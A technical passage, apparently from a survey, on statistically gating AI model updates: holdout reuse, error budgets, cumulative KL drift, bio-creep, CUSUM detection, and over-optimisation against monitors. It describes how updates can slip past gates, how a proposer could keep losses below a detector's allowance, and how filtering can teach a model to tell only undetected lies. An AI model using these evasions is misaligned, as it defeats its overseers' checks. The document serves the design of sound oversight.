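Dwork and colleagues designed another algorithm, Thresholdout, to answer many questions about a hidden dataset without letting anyone overfit to it. In a gated process, the proposer would have its own practice anchors and the operator would keep a hidden set. For each candidate, the algorithm would do the following:

1. Calculate the average score on the practice anchors and on the hidden ones.
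2. Compare the difference between the two averages with a threshold plus random noise.
3. If the difference is below the noisy threshold, return the practice score, which the proposer already knows.
4. If it is above, return the hidden score plus noise and deduct one from a fixed budget.
5. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

Suppose the threshold is 0.03. If a candidate scores 0.02 on the practice anchors and 0.03 on the hidden ones, the algorithm will probably return 0.02, and the proposer learns only that the scores roughly agree. If the hidden score is 0.09, the proposer gets a noisy version of that figure and the budget falls by one.

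The noise provides differential privacy, which means that replacing any one hidden anchor would barely change the probability of any sequence of answers. Dwork and colleagues prove that a proposer working from such answers is unlikely to find a candidate whose hidden score is far from its true score. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the number of hidden anchors, but the number that count against the budget can grow only about as fast as the square of the number of anchors.

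Thresholdout is less practical than these growth rates suggest. For 100 questions, a budget of five, and an error of at most 0.1 with 95% probability, the constants in the proof require about 6.9 million hidden anchors. The counting bound for 100 yes-or-no decisions requires about 3,650. Thresholdout would need fewer anchors than the counting bound only after roughly 380,000 questions, though it also gives numerical estimates. Dwork and colleagues note that tighter constants are possible. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) describes a related method that releases only yes-or-no answers.

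### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's own solution, the Ladder, reports a new score only when it clearly beats the previous best. It works in three steps:

1. Calculate the new entry's error on the hidden data.
2. If the error is lower than the best so far by more than a margin η, round it to the nearest multiple of η and report it as the new best.
3. Otherwise, report the old best again.

With a margin of 0.01 and a best error of 0.30, an entry with an error of 0.295 gets the answer 0.30, while one with an error of 0.284 gets 0.28. An entrant who makes small changes to exploit noise in the hidden data therefore sees no change in the answer after most of them.

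The proof again counts possible histories. Errors lie between 0 and 1, so the lowest reported error can fall by η only about 1/η times, however many entries there are. Every answer can be reconstructed from a short list of when those improvements occurred and what they were. With a suitable margin, the error in the reported best is at most proportional to (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). For 4,000 hidden labels, going from 100 to 10,000 entries raises this bound by only about 11%, while the √(k/n) bias from the attack can grow tenfold.

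The margin is hard to choose in advance, so Blum and Hardt also tested a version that sets it automatically, to one standard error of the difference between the new entry and the best one. The attack produced only a small bias in this version's scores. They also applied this version to 1,785 entries from a real Kaggle competition, where it changed the leading ranks only slightly. That competition had little overfitting to prevent, so the result mainly shows that the Ladder did no harm.

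The Ladder is accurate only for the best score so far. That is enough for a gate that accepts an update only if it beats that score, but a drift gate with a fixed limit also needs accurate scores for the many acceptable updates that don't beat it.

### Test reuse in practice

Researchers have reused popular test sets far more than these bounds suggest is safe, usually with mild effects. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) reviews earlier work in which researchers built new test sets for two image benchmarks. Accuracy fell by 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and 11–14% on ImageNet, but differences between the old and new data explained most of the drop, and the ranking of models stayed largely the same. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) cites a study of a hundred Kaggle competitions that found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

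Fregonara and colleagues also trained 36,000 models to measure the effect of choosing settings on the test set. In each run, they tried 30 random settings and compared the one that did best on separate validation data with the one that did best on the test data. The two choices had the same test accuracy in 48% of runs on CIFAR-10, 41% on a small synthetic image task and 13% on a language task, nearly always because they were the same setting. Choosing on the test data gave a statistically detectable advantage on every benchmark, but on these three the average advantage was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs for 20 of 24 combinations of benchmark and model design. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) likewise found no overtuning in about 60% of the searches it examined.

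One explanation is that the candidates are less varied than the bound allows. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) argues that similarity between models reduces the harm from reusing a test set, because models that make the same mistakes give a researcher fewer distinct chances to exploit noise. Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers who use a test set only to check whether they have clearly beaten their previous best are in effect following the Ladder.

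This evidence is only partly reassuring for a gate. Rankings stay the same if every score is inflated by a similar amount, but a gate compares a score with a fixed limit, so inflation can cause a false acceptance. Refusal tests also have only two outcomes, and *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) proves that worst-case overfitting takes fewer queries when there are fewer classes. Also, 30 settings are very few compared with the thousands of updates that a gate might judge for a continually trained model.

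### Fresh data and an error budget

An operator can avoid the leak by testing each candidate on data that played no part in any earlier decision. For example, *SoftModel* (Xie, 2026) describes a model that adopts a change only if the changed version beats the current one on the newest part of a labelled data stream kept out of training. Even with fresh data, chance passes still accumulate as the operator tests more candidates. If any higher score is enough, a candidate that is no better than the current model passes almost half the time.

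Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, combine fresh data with an error budget. A Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, is a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful. Such proofs are very hard to obtain for complex learning systems, so Wu and colleagues replace them with a statistical test of whether the candidate improves a chosen score:

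1. The proposer makes candidates and screens them on development data.
2. The operator freezes one candidate, the current model, the scoring rule and the test.
3. The operator reserves part of the error budget for this attempt, which counts even if the attempt fails.
4. Both models run on fresh confirmation data, and the candidate replaces the current model only if it passes the test.
5. The proposer continues from whichever model is now current.

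The error budget δ is the highest acceptable probability of ever adopting a change that isn't an improvement. Attempt k may wrongly pass with probability at most

α_k = δ / [k(k + 1)].

If δ = 0.05, the level δ/[k(k + 1)] is 0.025 for attempt 1, 0.0083 for attempt 2 and 0.00045 for attempt 10. Because 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), neighbouring terms cancel in the sum of the levels, so the total never exceeds δ.

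The candidate for attempt k is frozen before its confirmation data are seen, so if it is no improvement, it passes with probability at most α_k, regardless of what happened in earlier attempts. By the union bound, the probability that any such candidate ever passes is at most the sum of the α_k, which is at most δ. The attempts don't have to be independent, so the proposer can use all earlier results to choose the next candidate.

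The amount of fresh data needed per test grows slowly as the levels shrink. By Wu and colleagues' formula for a fixed-size test, about 9,500 examples are enough to accept an improvement of 0.05 with 90% probability at attempt 1, 14,700 at attempt 10 and 20,100 at attempt 100. An operator who split the same budget equally among a year of hourly updates could still need about 20,000 examples per update, or 175 million in all.

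Wu and colleagues tested the method on a small numerical problem, choosing how finely to divide an interval when estimating integrals. The score was the share of 36 integrals estimated to within a given tolerance. They ran each rule 2,000 times at each tolerance, with 40 rounds per run. Screening used eight examples, and the confirmation tests used up to 1,024 more, with either a 5% error rate every time or the shrinking levels of the error budget.

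| Tolerance and rule | Runs that adopted a non-improving change | Final score | Examples per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001, screening only | 76.5% | 75.82% | 320 |
| 0.001, 5% per test | 0% | 77.68% | 2,634 |
| 0.001, error budget | 0% | 77.66% | 2,848 |
| 0.001, reject everything | 0% | 47.22% | 0 |
| 0.0001, screening only | 0% | 60.96% | 320 |
| 0.0001, 5% per test | 0% | 60.96% | 859 |
| 0.0001, error budget | 0% | 60.96% | 1,021 |
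| 0.0001, reject everything | 0% | 33.33% | 0 |

At the looser tolerance, every screening-only run that adopted a non-improving change adopted at least one that lowered the score. The confirmation tests prevented this and slightly raised the final score, but they used eight to nine times as many examples. The error budget did no better than the ordinary 5% test. At the stricter tolerance, screening alone made no mistakes, so confirmation used more examples without any benefit.

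A separate simulation shows how the error budget can block real improvements. The proposals included large improvements (whose size varied between settings), small improvements of 0.05, changes with no effect and harmful changes.

| Size of large improvements | Rule | Runs that adopted a non-improving change | Improvements adopted per run | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5% per test | 3.95% | 5.36 | 1.30 |
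| 0.25 | Error budget | 0.15% | 5.03 | 1.25 |
| 0.10 | 5% per test | 3.95% | 1.30 | 0.12 |
| 0.10 | Error budget | 0.15% | 0.32 | 0.03 |

When even the large improvements were only 0.10, the error budget reduced the total gain by about three-quarters. Nearly all the errors it prevented were approvals of changes with no effect. Without the budget, harmful changes were approved in only one run in 2,000. Part of the loss came from an inefficient test, which had only a 4.6% chance of confirming an improvement of 0.10 at attempt 10. But no test limited to the same 512 examples could have raised that chance above 14.6% at that error level.

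A drift gate could require evidence that any damage from an update is below some tolerance, instead of counting harmless changes as errors. This would let more updates through, but small losses within the tolerance could add up over many updates.

Wu and colleagues also ran the full procedure on an image classifier, for only two attempts. The first candidate gained 11.7 percentage points on development data and 11.9 on the confirmation images, so it replaced the original model. The second gained 0.43 points on development data but lost 0.02 on the confirmation images, and the gate rejected it.

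Both tests drew 25,000 images at random from the same pool of 49,968. Wu and colleagues prove that such redrawing is valid for accuracy on that pool, but they warn that repeated feedback could improve performance only on the pool. An operator who keeps redrawing from one store of anchors has the same problem, and needs new examples from real use to get the full guarantee there.

### Seldonian algorithms

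Earlier work in reinforcement learning also required statistical evidence before an update. *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, a 2015 paper by Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, describes algorithms that use part of the data to choose a new policy and the rest to test it. The user sets a minimum performance and an acceptable probability of error. The old policy stays in place unless the test supports the new one at that confidence level.

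The test usually has to use data from an older policy. The algorithm therefore gives more weight to recorded episodes that are more likely under the new policy and less weight to those that are less likely. This works only if the environment stays the same and the older policy sometimes took the actions that the new one would take.

Thomas and other colleagues later generalised the idea to Seldonian algorithms. Users specify behaviour to avoid, and the algorithm returns "no solution found" if it cannot show with enough confidence that its solution avoids that behaviour. Rejection is therefore a normal result when data are scarce.

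A monitor that is used repeatedly still needs an overall error budget. The 2015 paper included a version for repeated improvement, but Wu and colleagues point out that a guarantee for each use does not cover the whole run.

### Updates that change the data

An error budget limits false acceptances, but each test measures an update's effect only on the data used, and accepting the update can change the tasks the model later receives. For example, if a coding assistant becomes better at database work, users may give it more database tasks, including riskier ones that were rare in the confirmation data. The test correctly measured the update's effect on the old mix of tasks, but the effect on the new mix may be different.

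The bound on false acceptances can still hold if every test uses fresh data from the current mix. But we can no longer conclude that the model keeps improving over the whole run, because that conclusion requires every test to measure the same score on the same distribution.

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) identifies several other guarantees with this weakness. They all assume that something stays independent of the learner, and a system that generates its own data may violate that assumption.

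| Guarantee | What must not depend on the learner |
|---|---|
| Limits on forgetting | The sequence of tasks |
| Convergence of training on preferences | The preferences that define the training problem |
| Correct credit for the actions behind a reward | The environment |
| Safe policy improvement | The environment |
| An optimal library of reusable code | The programs from which the library is built |

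Sengupta notes that when an assumption is violated, the proof no longer applies, but the conclusion may still be true. Repeated retraining can still converge if the model has little influence on its data. In one standard result, each retraining changes the model by at most s × c times as much as the previous one did, where s measures how strongly the data respond to the model and c depends on the shape of the loss. If s = 0.2 and c = 4, the factor is 0.8, so each change is at least a fifth smaller than the last, and after ten further retrainings the changes are at most 11% of their original size. If s = 0.3 and c is still 4, the factor is 1.2 and the result no longer guarantees convergence.

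Sengupta's system, SEA, reduces the problem by freezing the base model. It changes only the surrounding software, such as prompts and tools, and a small component that selects instructions. Proposed changes go through statistical gates that share an error budget, and one gate widens its margin of error to allow for an update's effect on later data. Sengupta leaves open whether the original guarantees hold in this setting.

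The experiments don't answer that question either. On 52 coding tasks, SEA's mechanisms raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with one base model and from 29 to 34 with another, but each result came from a single run. Sengupta left the gate for software changes out of the live coding runs because it took too long, and none of the runs updated the models' weights.

### AI agents as proposers

An AI agent can propose and test changes much faster than a human researcher, so it can use up a test set sooner. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) studied this with agents based on Anthropic's Claude models. The agents edited training code and submitted models for evaluation on eight datasets for tasks such as image classification and language modelling. They could use the validation examples only through an evaluation program, because the examples were outside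 their workspace.

In one condition, the agent learned only whether each model had beaten its previous best. This one-bit version of the Ladder matched or outperformed full numerical scores. It also made the information leak easy to bound. With 5,000 validation examples, 50 submissions and at most seven improvements, the 95% limit on the error is 2.4 percentage points for the first model and 4.7 for the seventh improvement. Allowing any sequence of 50 yes-or-no answers would raise the limit to 6.2 points.

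Agents did overfit when Bertran and colleagues gave them access to the validation data and told them to maximise validation performance by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on separate held-out data. The earlier findings that reusing a test does little harm may therefore depend on researchers not trying to exploit the test.

Bertran and colleagues also found a way to detect such overfitting. Another agent compressed the strategy behind a model into a prompt of a few dozen tokens, and a fresh agent tried to reproduce the result from that prompt and the training data alone. The fresh agent could mostly reproduce the results of ordinary strategies, because a few words can specify a familiar architecture and optimiser. Gains that depended on quirks of the validation data disappeared. The method flagged every overfitted checkpoint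 and correctly cleared 91% of the others. An operator could test a suspicious update in the same way, but would have to train it again.

Many agents working in parallel make the leak worse if they share results. Suppose 50 agents each receive 20 decisions about the same 1,000 anchors. The error limit is 0.09 for an agent working alone, but if every agent can see all the results, they act as one proposer with 1,000 decisions, and the limit rises to 0.59. The Ladder has a similar weakness. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of test data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts an entrant controls.

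These calculations assume that the agents learn about the anchors only through the gate's decisions. The bounds fail if the anchors come from a public benchmark that was in an agent's training data. Wu and colleagues also assume that no candidate can alter the evaluator, the confirmation data or the record of the error budget, which is a serious requirement when the candidates come from an agent that writes code.

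In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) consider agents that can also expand the range of models they search. In their example, an agent may raise the degree of a polynomial classifier whenever this seems to help. Each increase looks minor, but a polynomial of degree 1,000 can reproduce any yes-or-no labelling of 1,001 different points on a line, even a random one. They therefore propose accepting a change only if it passes two gates. It must improve the validation score by a set margin, and the whole range of models the agent could reach must stay below a complexity limit that depends on the amount of training data. They prove that without some such limit, an agent can make a learnable task unlearnable through changes that each appear to be improvements.

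## Slow drift made of updates that each pass

A gate can apply its limit correctly to every update and still let a model change a great deal. This happens when the gate compares each update with the last accepted model, because each acceptance moves the reference. Trust region policy optimisation works this way on purpose. It limits each update to 0.01 nats but does not limit the total change over a run. A per-update limit gives little protection to a property that should not change at all.

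### The total after 100 updates

For small changes, KL divergence behaves like a squared distance. An update u has a divergence of about ½uᵀFu, where F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive the model's output probabilities are to changes in its weights. If n updates each have a divergence of ε, and c is the average cosine of the angle between pairs of updates (measured using F), the total is about

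nε[1 + (n − 1)c].

The table gives the total for 100 updates of 0.01 nats each.

| Average cosine between updates | Total divergence (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0 (unrelated directions) | 1 |
| 0.01 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 11 |
| 1 (same direction) | 100 |

When the updates point in unrelated directions, their divergences add up. When they all point in the same direction, the combined update is 100 times as long as a single one, so its divergence is 10,000 times as large.

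The approximation treats F as constant, but F changes as the model changes. Suppose, for example, that a model refuses a dangerous request with probability 0.99, and each update lowers that probability by the most allowed under a limit of 0.01 nats from the last accepted model.

| Updates | Probability of refusal | Actual divergence from the original | Approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
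| 5 | 79% | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 46% | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| 15 | 15% | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 0.4% | 5.5 | 4.0 |

The approximation is too high at first and too low by the twentieth update. By 100 aligned updates, the model has left the region where the formula works, so the real total could be quite different from the 100 nats it gives. In this example, though, all the harm is done long before the hundredth update. A gate that measured drift from the original model, with a limit of 0.05 nats, would have rejected the third update.

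Hoy and Celik's language models drifted more mildly, ending 1.56 bits per token from the original although each merge was limited to 0.7.

### Why optimised updates point the same way

In a model with a million weights, two random updates are almost at right angles, with a typical cosine of about 0.001, positive or negative. Noise alone therefore produces a total close to the 1 nat in the first row.

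Every training step optimises the same objective. If the gate shortens an update, most of the training gain is still available in the same direction, so the next candidate tends to point that way again. For example, a candidate with a divergence of 1 nat fails a limit of 0.01 nats, but a step one-tenth as long passes. Ten such steps add up to the full update that the gate rejected.

Even a small shared component matters in the long run. The coding assistant's users reward it for refusing less often, but each day's feedback also contains a lot of noise, so the shared direction might account for only 1% of an update's squared length. The average cosine between two updates is then 0.01, so an operator who compared successive updates would find them nearly unrelated. But after about 100 updates, the shared direction contributes as much as the noise to the squared length of the total change, and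 after 1,000 it contributes ten times as much.

Optimised updates don't always move a model in the same direction. The gain in one direction may run out, or new data may pull the model back. An operator can check by comparing the total divergence from an old model with the sum of the divergences from each update. A total well above the sum indicates that the updates share a direction.

### Bio-creep

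A similar problem arises in non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new treatment is worse than an existing one by less than a chosen margin. Suppose the margin is 5 percentage points, and each of ten new drugs is tested against the one before it and is 4 points less effective. If the trials are large enough, all ten drugs pass, and the last is 40 points less effective than the original. Medical statisticians call this gradual decline bio-creep.

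Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated the same process for software that diagnoses patients. They measured each model's sensitivity (the share of ill patients it identifies) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). A new model was acceptable if it was at most 5 points worse than the reference on either measure and better on at least one. They compared six policies:

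- Blind approves every update.
- Fixed never approves an update.
- Reset tests each new model against the last approved one.
- Baseline tests each new model against the original.
- BAC tests each new model against every model approved so far. It also limits the expected number of bad approvals, here to 0.2 in any window of 15 time points.
- BABR uses the same comparisons as BAC, but permits more errors after a model proves better than the previous benchmark.

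BABR counts new benchmarks instead of approvals because a manufacturer could inflate the number of approvals by alternating between two models that are acceptable replacements for each other.

In the main test of bio-creep, each proposed model was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated. Each change was acceptable on its own, but two in a row lowered both measures by 1.25 points. A well-meaning manufacturer could propose such models while trying to make its software simpler or cheaper.

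In a second test, the proposals improved for 15 time points, then alternated between declining for ten and improving for ten. In a third, every proposal was 4 points better than the current model on both measures. The table gives specificity, and sensitivity was within about half a point of it in these tests.

| Policy | Gradual decline, final | Alternating, final | Large improvements, average over the run |
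|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | – | 71.2% | 79.0% |
| Fixed | 78.7% | 69.7% | 68.2% |
| Reset | 71.9% | 80.1% | 77.0% |
| Baseline | 77.8% | 74.9% | 77.8% |
| BAC | 78.1% | 79.9% | 75.3% |
| BABR | 78.2% | 79.9% | 75.7% |

Reset lost almost 7 points under gradual decline, while the other policies that tested updates lost less than 1. But Baseline did badly when the proposals alternated, because once the model had improved, later versions could lose much of the gain and still be better than the original. A fixed reference therefore prevents a slow decline below the starting point but does not protect later improvements.

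BAC and BABR avoided both problems by comparing each model with all its approved predecessors. But they adopted large improvements more slowly, which lowered average specificity by 1 to 2 points relative to Reset.

Feng and colleagues ran each simulation 50 times and mostly assumed that the patient population stayed the same. When they made the ranking of models change over time, BAC ended with a specificity of 63.2%, compared with 77.2% for the original model. They concluded that neither BAC nor BABR could control errors indefinitely without giving up many useful updates. They suggested that experts could do a full review every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

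### Change control plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can now approve changes to a device in advance. A predetermined change control plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make and the tests each change must pass. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each one.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) advises manufacturers to compare each newly modified device with both the original and the last modified version. This combines the references used by Baseline and Reset but omits the versions in between. The guidance also asks manufacturers to assess the cumulative impact of the planned changes. Manufacturers propose their own acceptance criteria for the FDA to review, so the protection against slow decline depends on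 how strict those criteria are.

A separate rule prevents manufacturers from building a chain of comparisons out of changes the FDA has not reviewed. Many devices reach the market because their manufacturers show that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device, called the predicate. If the predicate has a change control plan, the manufacturer must show equivalence to the version that existed before any changes under that plan. A modified version can serve as a predicate only after the FDA clears it in a later submission.

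In August 2025 the FDA published a new final edition, which is also nonbinding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. According to a legal alert by the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), the impact assessment covers changes individually and cumulatively, and most changes to a plan itself require a new submission.

It is less clear how the FDA will treat generative AI devices, which may depend on a model that another company updates. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes an FDA discussion paper that lists change control plans as one possible approach. In the paper, the FDA also asks how manufacturers should detect changes to another company's model that could affect safety.

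### CABA's bound for a sequence of updates

Ariq and Shahid extend their bound on average reward from one update to a sequence. For a task of H steps, the average reward after T updates differs from its original value by at most

min{1, Σ √(Hκₜ/2)},

where the sum runs over all T updates and κₜ is the valid limit on divergence for update t (ε + Lρ, as before).

The square root comes from Pinsker's inequality, which limits how much the probability of any event can change for a given KL divergence. The terms add because the total change in average reward is at most the sum of the individual changes.

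As before, the bound is uninformative once it reaches 1. How soon it does depends on the length of the task and the limit on each update.

| Steps in the task | Limit per update (nats) | Updates until the bound is empty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 15 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 7 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 5 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 2 |

Keeping the bound below 0.1 for 1,000 updates on a one-step task would require each update to stay within 0.00000002 nats, which would allow almost no learning.

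The bound is pessimistic for unrelated updates but fairly close for updates that point the same way. In the earlier refusal example, where each refusal earns a reward of 1, ten updates lowered the average reward by 0.53, compared with a bound of 0.71. Justifying a much tighter bound would therefore require evidence that the updates do not all point the same way.

An operator can avoid the sum by measuring the current model directly against the original. If the divergence is at most 0.05 nats on every protected input, the average reward on a one-step task has changed by at most 0.16, regardless of how many updates came between. Ariq and Shahid recommend tracking performance on older tests and drift from both the previous model and a stable reference, though their gate controls only drift from the previous model.

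### Fixed references and cumulative budgets

A fixed reference is the simplest protection against slow drift, but it eventually blocks legitimate learning. Suppose each useful update has a divergence of 0.0005 nats, and the limit on total divergence from the reference is 0.5 nats. The limit allows 31 updates if they all point the same way, and 1,000 if their directions are unrelated, or about six weeks of hourly updates. The pressure on the monitor grows as the model approaches the limit.

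The operator can delay this by measuring drift only on anchors for the protected property. A model that learns a new programming language would then use little of the limit, as long as its answers to dangerous requests stayed the same.

A cumulative budget adds up the divergence of each accepted update instead, so the operator doesn't have to keep running the original model. But this sum underestimates the total divergence when the updates move the model in the same direction. In the refusal example, the sum after 20 updates is 0.2 nats, while the actual divergence is 5.5 nats.

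Adding the square roots and squaring the result is safer, because it assumes that every update points the same way. With a budget of 0.5 nats, this rule permits seven updates of 0.01 nats, since (7 × 0.1)² = 0.49. The rule is far too strict for unrelated updates, and it counts an update that reverses an earlier one as more drift. It also relies on the same quadratic approximation, so the operator should still compare the current model with the original periodically.

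### Detecting small losses with CUSUM

Some losses are too small to stand out from the noise in any one measurement. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) test, a method from industrial quality control, adds them up over many updates. After update t, the running total is

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k),

where xₜ is the measured loss from that update and k is an allowance for noise. The test raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h. Because S can't fall below zero, a long period of good results does not hide a later decline.

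Suppose a gate measures how much each update lowers a model's refusal rate on fresh prompts, and rejects any update with a measured drop of more than 1.5 percentage points. The measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.5 points. In the run below, k is 0.25 and h is 2. The first four updates don't lower the true refusal rate, and each later update lowers it by 0.5 points.

| Update | Measured loss (points) | CUSUM total |
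|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.35 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 0.30 |
| 7 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 1.10 |
| 9 | 0.7 | 1.55 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.40 |
| 11 | 0.8 | 1.95 |
| 12 | 0.6 | 2.30 (alarm) |

All 12 updates pass the gate, but the CUSUM test detects the decline after eight harmful updates, when the refusal rate has fallen by 4 points. The gate alone would reject only about one in 44 harmful updates like these. The last update at which the CUSUM total was zero also suggests where to roll back to, which in this run is the model after update 4.

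A standard approximation gives an average of about eight harmful updates before an alarm, and one false alarm in roughly 340 harmless updates. With hourly updates, that is a false alarm about every two weeks. Raising h to 2.5 would reduce false alarms to about one in 940 harmless updates, but increase the average delay to ten harmful updates.

CUSUM is slower to detect losses smaller than the allowance, k. If each update lowers the refusal rate by only 0.1 points, the alarm takes about 100 updates on average, by which time the rate has fallen 10 points. A proposer that learned k could keep its losses below it. The false-alarm rate is valid only if measurement errors are independent, so the gate in this example uses fresh prompts for every update. A periodic comparison with the original model would detect a slow loss that CUSUM misses.

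### Renewing the reference

An operator who wants a model to keep learning eventually has to choose a new reference. If the gate does this automatically whenever the model reaches the limit, it no longer limits total drift. It works like a per-update limit with larger steps. Under the quadratic approximation, ten periods of 0.5 nats in the same direction would put the model about 50 nats from the original reference.

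The operator can instead replace the reference only after a full evaluation, and keep measuring total loss against the original model. For example, if the original refuses 99% of dangerous requests, the operator might permit a loss of 0.5 percentage points in each period and 1 point in total.

| Period | Refusal rate at the start | Lowest rate permitted | If each renewal reset the count |
|---|---|---|---|
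| 1 | 99.0% | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| 2 | 98.5% | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| 3 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 97.5% |
| 10 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 94.0% |

The table shows the worst case, in which the model's refusal rate falls as far as the gate allows in every period. From the third period on, the model can still learn, because the gate measures ordinary drift from the new reference, but its refusal rate cannot fall any further. If the refusal rate improves, the operator can confirm the improvement on fresh prompts and raise the minimum to protect the gain, as BAC does.

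The error budget should also carry over across renewals of the reference. Wu and colleagues warn that restarting a run must not silently reset the count of attempts, and it is just as tempting to reset the count when adopting a new reference.

A permanent minimum can also preserve a mistake, such as refusing legitimate medical questions because they resemble dangerous ones. Ariq and Shahid therefore want explicit, human-authorised exceptions for updates that correct harmful old behaviour. The operator could remove the affected prompts from the protected set, record why, and keep the original count for the others.

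## When the monitor's score becomes part of the training signal

A gate uses a monitor's score to judge updates that the proposer has already made. Developers can also use the score in training itself, which puts the monitor under far more optimization pressure. In some experiments this has improved the model, while in others the model has only learned to pass the monitor's checks.

### From a test to a target

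A monitor can lose its value even if nobody trains on its score. Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, discusses monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. He warns that developers select for misbehaviour that evades the monitor whenever they patch the problems it finds, use its results to guide their training methods, or suppress the outputs it flags. He distinguishes these selection effects from training directly against the monitor.

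Patching puts the least pressure on a monitor. Suppose a model has ten faults, and the developers fix the eight that the monitor can detect. The model is better, but the monitor now reports no faults even though two remain. A clean result after patching is therefore weaker evidence that the model has no faults than a clean result on the first audit would have been.

Choosing training settings by the monitor's score adds more pressure toward misbehavior that the monitor misses. Suppose one configuration produces a model that misbehaves in 4% of tasks, and the monitor detects every case. Another produces a model that misbehaves in 6% of tasks, and the monitor detects half of them. The measured rates are 4% and 3%, so the developers keep the worse configuration.

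Filtering applies the score to every training example. Suppose 100 of a model's 1,000 answers are deceptive and the monitor catches 90. Once the developers remove those, 10 of the remaining 910 answers (1.1%) are deceptive. They then train the model on these 910 answers, generate new ones and filter again. If the model copies this mix, the result depends on why the monitor missed those 10. If the monitor had a 10% chance of missing each lie, the second round cuts the rate to about 0.1%. If it always misses one particular kind of lie, the rate stays at 1.1%, and the model learns to tell only that kind of lie.

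The monitor's score influences training most when it is part of the reward or the loss. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more common, including any that score high because of the monitor's errors. If the monitor is differentiable, its gradients also steer training toward higher scores. Discarding failed models, by contrast, gives training no guidance.

Schulz lists several reasons why developers might train on a reasoning monitor anyway. Doing so can suppress some unwanted behaviour, improve performance, clean up the reasoning before users see it and remove text that might create legal trouble. A drift monitor's score is often part of the training signal from the start, because the KL penalty in RLHF subtracts a drift score from the reward.

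### Over-optimisation curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured how a true score changes as optimisation pushes up a proxy for it. They used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, which made the true score easy to measure. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with the gold model and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of those labels. They then optimised GPT-3 models against the proxies in two ways: best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, and reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights.

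Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and let R be the gain in the gold score. The results fitted two formulas:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α and β are constants for a given proxy. A larger α increases the gain from early optimisation, and a larger β makes further optimisation cancel that gain sooner. For best-of-n sampling, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak.

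The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so we can express the curve as a function of n. The table uses illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Answers to choose from (n) | KL (nats) | d | Gain in true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

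Choosing from 10 answers achieves 83% of the best possible gain, which is more than choosing from 60,000 achieves. In the experiments, the proxy score kept rising after the gold score had peaked, so a developer who saw only the proxy would not have known when to stop. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for n up to 1,000, and its predictions then held for n up to 60,000.

Better proxies allowed more optimisation. Larger reward models had a lower β, and those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger language model peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller one, but reinforcement learning used much more KL than best-of-n sampling for a similar gain. A drift limit that suits one kind of proposer may therefore be far too loose for another.

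*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that learn from pairs of answers without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgements as the true score, the curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic fit. Over-optimisation can therefore occur even without an explicit proxy score to push up. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) studies how the KL limit should depend on the number of human comparisons used to train the proxy. A limit that worked for one proxy may not work for the next, because the peak moves as the proxy improves.

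### The case against training on monitors

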